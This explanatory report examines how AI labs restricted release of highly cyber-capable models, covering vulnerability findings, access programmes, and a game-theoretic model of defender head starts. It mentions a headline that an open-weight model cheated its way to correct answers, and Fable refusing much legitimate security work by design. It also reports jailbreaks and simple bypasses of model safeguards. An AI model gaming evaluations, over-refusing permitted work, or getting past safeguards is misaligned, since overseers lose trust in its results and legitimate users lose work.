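On 7 April 2026, Anthropic returned to withholding when it said it did not plan to make its model Mythos Preview generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were nine technology or security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and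 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and hoped eventually to offer models as strong as Mythos to everyone. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos's testers worried most about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and then combine them into a complete attack.

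The testers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy then checked whether the finding was real and important.

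In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not consider that flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

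In the most alarming comparison, the testers gave two models known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' JavaScript code. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Understanding AI put its success rate at 72%, but noted that the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so the exploits would not have let a website take over a user's computer. Most of the successes relied on the same two flaws, and in a version without them the model generally made only partial progress.

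### Testing the claims

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic published hashes of some findings and hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But Anthropic had chosen and paid the contractors, and the 198 reports were a small part of the total.

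Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) recounts the debate that followed over whether Anthropic was exaggerating a fairly normal improvement. The company had an obvious interest in exaggerating. But unlike OpenAI in 2019, it offered specific findings that others could eventually confirm, and some were soon confirmed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any exercises at that level. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

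The simulated company had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether a well-defended network would withstand it. The model at first failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but Anthropic says it had completed that one too by late May. These results support the claim of a real advance. They also support restricting the model, because many hospitals and small firms have poorly defended networks.

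### What the partners found

By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to Anthropic's first published results. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These are mostly the partners' own counts, and Anthropic withheld the details to protect users who did not yet have a patch.

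Mozilla published more than the others. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The security writer Bruce Schneier called this "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with roughly 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

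Not all of the 271 flaws would have let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if normal browsing can trigger it and the resulting crash looks exploitable, but it usually doesn't build an exploit to confirm this. Firefox also runs websites in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few privileges, so an attacker normally needs to exploit several flaws in sequence. Mozilla's logs recorded many attempts by the model to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. They all failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

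More than 100 people contributed code to fix the flaws, and others sorted the reports, removed duplicates, reviewed patches and managed the releases. Mozilla could assign its own engineers to this work for weeks, but a volunteer who maintains a small program has no one to help.

### Whether public models could have found the same flaws

Restricting Mythos Preview would have kept little from attackers if models already on sale could find the same flaws, and this objection is partly right. Before it had access to Mythos, Mozilla used the publicly available Opus 4.6 to find flaws that led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own system for running models on its code, and even with Opus 4.6 this system found many unknown flaws, including some sandbox escapes.

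Anthropic compares the 271 flaws with the 22 and describes a more than tenfold increase. This probably gives the model too much credit, because Mozilla attributes the improvement both to better models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering out their mistakes, and its figures don't separate the two.

Carlini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running three models in the same way on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points, and the testers graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and only one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

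On these figures, public models could find many of the simpler flaws but were far behind at turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that public models find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. An attacker could narrow the gap by giving a weaker model many attempts instead of one, which this comparison doesn't test. A better test would give a small public model the same code, tools and budget as Mythos, and have people outside Anthropic judge the results.

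The evidence therefore supports restricting the building of exploits much more strongly than restricting the search for flaws. Keeping the whole model from the public was a cautious choice for the first weeks, when Anthropic had no reliable way to separate the two uses. But it also left defenders outside the programme without help in finding flaws, which carried less risk.

### More flaws than people can fix

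Anthropic also used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were of high or critical severity. At that stage, the reviewers' time limited progress more than the model did.

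Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The company said the count was low partly because many reports were recent, a typical serious flaw took two weeks to fix, and some maintainers patch without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November the share of reported flaws with a known patch was still about one in eight, although that figure covers flaws of every severity.

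Companies repaired their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't need to coordinate with a volunteer. A report by three security bodies, quoted in CyberScoop, predicted that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term as attackers used AI to move faster than defenders could patch.

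Finding more vulnerabilities does not help much where nobody has time to fix them. It can even do harm, since every report is another copy of the vulnerability's details that might leak. Anthropic's support for maintainers has gone mostly into finding and automated repair. The $100 million it promised in April and a further $35 million in August are credits for using Claude, while its direct donations in April came to $4 million. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches and sort reports, but somebody who knows the program still has to read the results, and credits don't pay for that person's time. A programme designed to help volunteer maintainers would spend a larger share on people and send reports no faster than maintainers could deal with them.

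### Who should get access first

At first most of the partners were American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Others spent two months lobbying for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. Starting with large firms makes sense because their patches can also protect customers who never had access to the model. For example, only Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows that endangers hundreds of millions of people. The case is weaker for a bank that uses the model mainly to protect itself, or for a security company that gains an advantage over competitors outside the programme.

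Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for what its four authors call Responsible Advanced Access. They warn that private, case-by-case decisions leave parts of the infrastructure uncovered, distort markets and breed mistrust, and release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them. All four work for Comcast, a telecommunications company that stands to gain from wider access, but their criteria don't favour telecommunications in particular. They want a public answer to five questions:

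- Who is eligible, and how can they apply?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order does access expand?
- Who convenes and coordinates the participants?
- Who sets the rules, and what happens to those who break them?

Anthropic answered the first question better in June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which were mostly missing from the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also gained access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*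 (2026).

Choosing recipients by the harm an attack would cause is defensible, and Aspen Digital recommends something close to it. A lab should also ask whether the applicant can fix the flaws it finds, whether its fixes will reach other people, and whether it could get the same protection from a supplier. A volunteer whose small program runs inside thousands of products can protect many people with a fix but is poorly equipped to make one, so that person needs help with repairs along with the model.

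Anthropic partly addressed the other questions. Members had to meet its security requirements, and it expected them to share what they learned as far as they could. It promised a public report within 90 days and published the first results within seven weeks. However, the company chose and coordinated the members and set the rules, which is the arrangement Aspen Digital objects to. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term. Such a body could publish its reasons for rejecting applicants and would have no models to sell them. But it would take time to set up, and in April the flaws already needed fixing.

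### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos. On 9 June it released such a model to the public as Fable 5, which blocks requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology and passes most of them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. ITPro reported that members of Project Glasswing moved to Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model.

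Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by giving up some precision, so Fable also refuses a good deal of legitimate security work. Penn described this approach to Axios as deliberately conservative.

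The split means the public also depends on Fable's safeguards to prevent misuse. An outsider needed an approved account or stolen weights to misuse Mythos Preview, but anyone with an ordinary account can look for a jailbreak in Fable, and within days Amazon had reported one to US officials. On the other hand, the public gained a stronger model for other uses, and Anthropic could adjust the safeguards without retraining or recalling the model. It has since changed Fable's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the latest Fable and Mythos are again one model with different safeguards.

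In August Anthropic found a way to reach defenders who lack the full abilities of either product. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't give the model their own instructions. Security companies can build the model into their products on similar terms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model towards an attack. This is a strict form of structured access, and it fits the evidence that exploits are the more dangerous output.

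Restricted release does not remove the risk altogether. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but anyone can copy open-source code. Someone who uploaded a popular open-source program to a customer account might get a list of its flaws, unless Anthropic checks for this.

### OpenAI's access for defenders

OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations before Fable came out, and its system was also described as two-tier by Axios. The strongest test of that system was GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy, and began selling it to the public within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers received the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI said it would expand access and loosen the restrictions for defenders through its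 Daybreak programme.

Both companies therefore let the public use a model that they consider dangerous in some hands, and rely on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Anthropic sells the restricted version under a separate name, while OpenAI describes its programme as different levels of safeguards on Astra. The risk is much the same either way, because an ordinary user who gets past the refusals reaches a very capable model, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the refusals. OpenAI's limits also block defenders who need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, until OpenAI admits them to Daybreak.

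Published scores don't show which company's restricted model is better at hacking. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on one cybersecurity test and 61% for a model it calls GPT-6 Cyber, but each lab's score comes from a different set of tasks. Companies also don't always decide alone who gets access to their models. The US government approved early customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it now takes part in Anthropic's strictest reviews.

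### How well labs vet their users

In October Anthropic stopped hand-picking partners and opened a public programme that anyone can apply to. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, with fewer blocks at each successive tier. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Red Team Access adds building exploits and breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access, which former Glasswing members receive, is for testing power grids, interbank payment systems and the like.

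Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid account, government photo identification and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Organisations also have to state that they use certain protections, such as a second login step. Anthropic mostly takes their word for this, which is the weakest part of the process. An identity check shows who an applicant is and makes them easier to trace later, but it reveals little about their intentions.

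The checks become stricter as the permitted uses become more dangerous. An established testing firm must show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. Red Team Access covers at most 75 people in an organisation, and Specialized Access covers at most 25. These rules would stop most opportunists, but a hostile state could probably set up a firm that met them or steal the account of one that did.

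Monitoring after approval has to catch some of what the application process misses. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos customers for 30 days by default and can withdraw access whenever it sees a violation. But some customers are exempt from data retention and can keep that exemption in the programme when they work on their own systems, so Anthropic has less to examine if one of them misuses the model. A better rule would drop the exemption for anyone allowed to build exploits, at least until Anthropic finishes developing a way for customers to store the data themselves in a form its automatic checks can read.

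A foreign grid operator that applies for the top tier has to explain, in a process that includes the US government, which of its own systems it wants to attack and why weaker tools are not enough. Some operators will go without access rather than give the US government this information.

Volunteers who maintain vulnerable programs have gained the most from the October rules. In April, they could get the model only if Anthropic noticed their project or accepted their application through its open-source programme. Now they can apply directly, with a passport and a paid subscription, and may have it by the end of the week.

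## How long defenders should have a model first

By October 2026, when volunteers could apply for access themselves, Anthropic's first partners had been using Mythos models for about six months. Each week of a head start gives defenders time to patch but keeps the model from everyone else who could use it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical game to find the point at which further delay does more harm than good. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it calculates a best delay of 24 weeks, assuming, among other things, that nobody else builds an equally capable model in the meantime.

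### The lab's choice and the race that follows

The game has three players: a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and announces how long it will keep its new model from the attacker. It has three kinds of policy to choose from:

- public release, in which both sides get the new model at once;
- defender-first release, in which the defender gets it immediately and the attacker gets it after a chosen number of weeks;
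- embargo, in which neither side gets it during the 48 weeks of the game and both keep using the previous model.

The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws in the same software. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. In each week-long round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. Shipping a tested patch always works, but the chance of success at any other step depends on the step and on which AI model that side has. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also take a shortcut by comparing the new version of the program with the old one and building an exploit from the difference.

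A working exploit does one unit of damage in every week that the attacker uses it against unpatched machines, and less as users install the patch. Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker wants only to cause damage and that both sides play as well as they can. Working backwards from the last week, they calculate how much damage to expect under each policy. The lab then picks the policy with the highest payoff:

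payoff = defender welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld)

Defender welfare here is a negative number that combines the expected damage with a small penalty for each step the defender attempts. A public release has no delay penalty, while an embargo incurs one for all 48 weeks. Economists had already applied similar reasoning to single software flaws. Landolt and colleagues cite a 2008 model in which it is best to set a deadline for publishing a flaw, rather than publish it immediately or never.

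### Why equal access favours the attacker

With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues estimate, either side has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in any week. The attacker then has a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit. The defender has a 31% chance per week of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so the expected time for each side is the sum over its steps:

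- attacker with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks
- defender with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks
- attacker with Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks

After a public release, the attacker has a working exploit about three weeks before the defender ships a patch. If the attacker still has only Opus 4.6, the defender ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready. The defender is no faster in that case, but the attacker is 4.6 weeks slower, mostly because writing the exploit takes longer.

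An embargo slows the defender as well as the attacker, so it doesn't have this effect. When both sides use Opus 4.6, the defender needs 13.2 weeks and the attacker still wins. The same calculation for the other models in the study shows how the race has changed.

| Model on both sides | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks | Defender, by 4.6 weeks |
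| o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks | Defender, by 1.6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks | Attacker, by 0.8 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues write that when both sides share a model, the attacker finishes first because the defender has more steps to complete. By their own estimates, this holds only for the three newest models. The figures for GPT-4o are very uncertain, since its estimated chance of writing an exploit is 4% a week, plus or minus 2 percentage points. But if the pattern is right, public releases used to be less of a problem than they are now, and labs that learned their habits from older models may underrate the value of giving defenders a head start.

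Machines remain vulnerable after a patch ships until users install it. In the game, a ninth of all machines install it each week, so full protection takes nine weeks. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 would on average start attacking a week and a half after the patch, when about 83% of machines are unprotected. If every step took exactly its average time, one flaw would cause the equivalent of 7.6 weeks of full damage after a public release, but 3.1 weeks if the attacker were a generation behind. The saving was smaller when Landolt and colleagues let the steps succeed or fail at random. With the head start ended at the best moment, it averaged about 2.2 weeks of full damage per flaw.

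### The best delay in the game

Landolt and colleagues solved the game for four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Because the success rates are uncertain, they drew 150 sets of plausible rates for each upgrade and found the best policy for each set, assuming a single flaw. Defender-first release was best in 80% to 95% of draws, and most often for the upgrade to Mythos Preview. For that upgrade, the best delay had a median of 12 weeks and fell between 9 and 15 weeks in most draws.

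With two flaws, the best delay for the same upgrade was 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, it lowered the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, and reduced the defender's damage and costs by 3.5 units. Subtracting 1.2 units for the delay leaves a net gain of 2.3. When both sides had the same model, improving it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed defender welfare.

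The best delay probably doubles because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time. One patch takes about 10 weeks on average and two take about 20, and the calculated delays are slightly longer than these times. A real software maker has many engineers and may have hundreds of flaws, so the delay it needs depends on how many repairs are waiting for each team. Someone who maintains a program alone and has just received forty reports would need far more than 24 weeks.

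The result also depends on the loss from waiting, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 units a week, so that the loss from a week's delay is a twentieth of the loss from a week of unhindered attacks through one flaw. They chose that value from the range in which the best delay is more than zero but shorter than the whole game. A lab that loses more from waiting would release sooner. They say the calculation supports a strategy, not a precise duration, and the case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 168 days.

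### Rates from a language model, and a defender who sees everything

Landolt and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.1, to estimate the success rates. They gave it five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, supplied each with test scores and system cards, and asked how likely each AI model was to complete each step. They used the spread among the five answers as the uncertainty in their 150 draws. The 80% to 95% therefore measures how robust the conclusion is to disagreement among five roles played by one language model, not the probability that defender-first release would be best in the real world.

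The panel may have underestimated how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. In Anthropic's direct comparison on Firefox, Opus 4.6 hardly ever produced a working exploit, while Mythos Preview often did. The panel's weekly rates for the two models were 14% and 26%. The test results are hard to compare with these rates, because an attacker can make hundreds of attempts in a week, and Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test browser that lacked some of the usual protections. But if the real gap was wider than the panel thought, a head start would protect defenders more than the game suggests.

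The defender in the game can also see how far the attacker has got with each flaw. Real defenders usually learn this only when they are attacked. Landolt and colleagues accept that this assumption favours the defender, but argue that it does not change which policy is best, because the protection comes from the difference in ability. That is plausible, but they did not solve a version in which the defender cannot see the attacker's progress. A defender who can't tell which of two flaws the attacker is working on may patch the wrong one first, and might need a longer head start to make up for it.

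Their attacker cares only about damage, which is unrealistic in the other direction. Real criminals pay for computing power and risk prison, so they would attack less often.

### Attackers who do not wait

In the game, the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the delay ends, because no partner's account is compromised and no one steals the weights. In practice, a longer delay gives both more time to happen. If, for illustration, the chance of a serious leak were 2% a week, the chance of at least one would be about 22% over 12 weeks and about 38% over 24. Adding partners shortens the queue of repairs but probably raises the weekly risk, so a lab that expands its programme may have to end the head start sooner.

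Attackers also improve without stealing anything. Lyptus Research found that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. An attacker who used only Opus 4.6 during a 24-week delay would miss nearly a full doubling, but Anthropic released a better model to the public nine days after it announced Mythos Preview.

The defender's model improves too. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 a month earlier. A lab could try to keep defenders ahead indefinitely by giving them each new model first. Landolt and colleagues leave such repeated releases and competition between labs for future work.

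### How far behind open-weight models are

Competition matters most when it produces an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the model's safeguards and use it unobserved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by four months on average since January.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short exercises it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI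 gives more weight to the short exercises because it had many more of them. CAISI, the US government's main AI testing body, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, though well behind the strongest closed American models. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

A delay of 168 days is about five and a half months, near the middle of AISI's range. If a lab waited that long, attackers would often have an equally capable open-weight model by the time the lab released its own. If the lag on short exercises is the better guide, they would have one about seven weeks earlier.

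Open-weight models are also cheap to run, so an attacker can make up for some lack of skill by trying more often. A long run of the network attack cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

AISI warned that its result could not show how soon an open-weight model would match the unusually large jump to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* provides a partial answer, reporting that in August Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, reached the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the lag is growing again, but it also doesn't suggest that the lag has shrunk further.

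### What became of Mythos Preview's head start

If Anthropic had followed the calculation exactly, Mythos Preview would have stayed with defenders until 22 September 2026. Several things happened before then.

| Date in 2026 | Week | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to its first partners |
| 16 April | 1 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 to the public |
| 23 April | 2 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
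| 9 June | 9 | Anthropic sells Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards |
| 14 August | 18 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to selected partners |
| Late August | 20 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 22 September | 24 | The calculated delay would have ended |

GPT-5.5 reduced the defenders' lead after 16 days. It became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, and that the tests available in April were too easy to reveal the difference. Defenders therefore kept an advantage in exploit writing, the step that accounts for most of the attacker's delay in the worked example. OpenAI could also monitor its users and refuse their requests.

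Fable 5 doesn't fit any of the policies in the game. Attackers who could not get past its safeguards still had to wait, but anyone with a good jailbreak had the new model 15 weeks before the calculated date. Landolt and colleagues mention safeguards as an extension of the game but have not added them.

The weights of GLM-5.3 were a much more serious matter. Anthropic tested the model on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs websites' code, and it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards. In another session, Anthropic's researchers used it to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments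 become wary of open weights, so its results need independent confirmation.

Outside evidence on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview is mixed. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Material it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined, so scores on familiar code may overstate its ability on unfamiliar code. GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview on some kinds of exploit but not in general.

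Where another lab had caught up, the head start ended about four weeks early. In the game, an attacker who gets an equal model needs 7.1 weeks to build an exploit instead of 11.7, whatever the first lab does with its own model. Losing the last four of 24 weeks would probably do limited harm, since a defender with two flaws to fix would on average have shipped both patches by then. An equal open-weight model released in week 4 would do far more harm. An attacker who began work that week would have an exploit by about week 11, nine weeks before the defender shipped the second patch.

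Z.ai gave its vetted security partners a two-week head start, withholding the weights while they evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. In the game, no defender can ship anything in two weeks, because each of the four steps takes at least a week. Real companies can be quicker, but they had a lot to do. Z.ai had listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects by the time of the announcement, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

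### Patching before time runs out

The value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates one at a time, the results depended most on how quickly the defender could write and test patches. A lab might therefore protect people as much by paying for programmers and testers as by waiting another month.

The defender in the game needs about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch after finding a flaw, but some companies are already faster. Anthropic's figure of two weeks for a typical serious open-source flaw is also shorter, though it leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Mozilla's engineers worked unusually fast in April, and the company wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", if they put other work aside.

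Installing patches is slower, and a better AI model at the lab doesn't speed it up. Landolt and colleagues took their nine weeks from an industry survey in which software companies needed 63 days on average to fix a flaw. They treat that average as the point at which every machine is safe. But if machines install a patch at a steady rate, the average machine has it halfway through the process. An average of nine weeks would then mean that the slowest machines take about 18, so users may stay exposed for much longer than the nine weeks assumed in the game.

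Turning patches into exploits has become easier in the meantime. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from 8 of them without help. It also used 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, to build 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Attackers no longer need a restricted model for this. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for six Firefox releases into exploits that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

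Those fixes were already public but had not reached users. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a change to its code before the update ships. In the game, the attacker sees a patch only when it ships, an assumption that overstates the defender's advantage for open-source software. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, but it can't hide the corrected code in the same way.

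Faster updates would remove much of this danger. With two flaws and slow installation, up to 54% of the attacker's exploits in the game come from studying patches. That share falls to almost nothing once about 45% of machines install a patch each week, a rate that would protect them all in a little over two weeks. Browsers that update themselves may come near this rate, but a hospital that has to test each update against its medical equipment will not. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open-weight releases says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

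The game also has only one defender, who always gets the model. A volunteer outside the programme is in the same position as a defender under an embargo: both the volunteer and the attacker have Opus 4.6, and the volunteer loses by a week and a half on average. After the public release, both sides have Mythos Preview and the volunteer's average loss grows to three weeks. The delay helps the volunteer only if someone inside the programme finds the flaws in the volunteer's software and helps fix them. A lab setting a release date should therefore consider how many of those fixes have reached users, as well as how much time has passed.

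### Models that help with biology

If a lab finds that its model can help design a dangerous virus, defenders would have to recognise the threat, develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people and distribute it. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. At that pace, nearly all of the game's 48 weeks would pass before most people had received a dose. Against a virus like HIV, defenders might never develop a vaccine.

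Without a remedy, only the attacker's access affects the damage, so releasing the model to defenders first protects people no better than an embargo of the same length. The game would still show a benefit from waiting, because it counts only harm up to week 48. In biology, waiting could simply postpone the harm beyond that point.

Biological attackers are slower too. Someone with a design still has to obtain materials, grow the virus and check that it works, and a language model can do little of that physical work. The expected times for each step add up, so a slow step accounts for most of the total. If the laboratory work takes two years, a model that cuts the design work from eight weeks to four shortens the total time by less than 4%. This makes the release of any one model less urgent, unless the model also helps with the laboratory work.

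A few biological defences do resemble software patches. DNA-screening software is one, so it makes sense to give its makers a new model first and wait until their fix is in use. But waiting would not reduce the dangers that screening can't stop. A lab should therefore restrict access to the ability to design a pathogen indefinitely, and lift the restriction only if an adequate defence appears. It is unclear how long this would keep the ability from attackers, since AISI cautions that its figures on open-weight models apply only to hacking.

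## How one lab's release changes the choices of the others

A lab can give defenders a head start only while no other lab releases an equal model. Suppose five labs have each trained a model that can take control of a computer through its browser, and a public release of any of them would do more harm than good. None of the labs knows this. Each makes its own estimate, cares only about the common good, and releases its model if the estimate is favourable. If each lab has a 10% chance of misjudging the release as good, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

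1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If ten labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful capability, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. For *N* labs that each err with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and compared it with auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Nobody in their model is selfish or biased. Each actor is as likely to underestimate the value of a release as to overestimate it, but the most optimistic actor determines whether the release happens.

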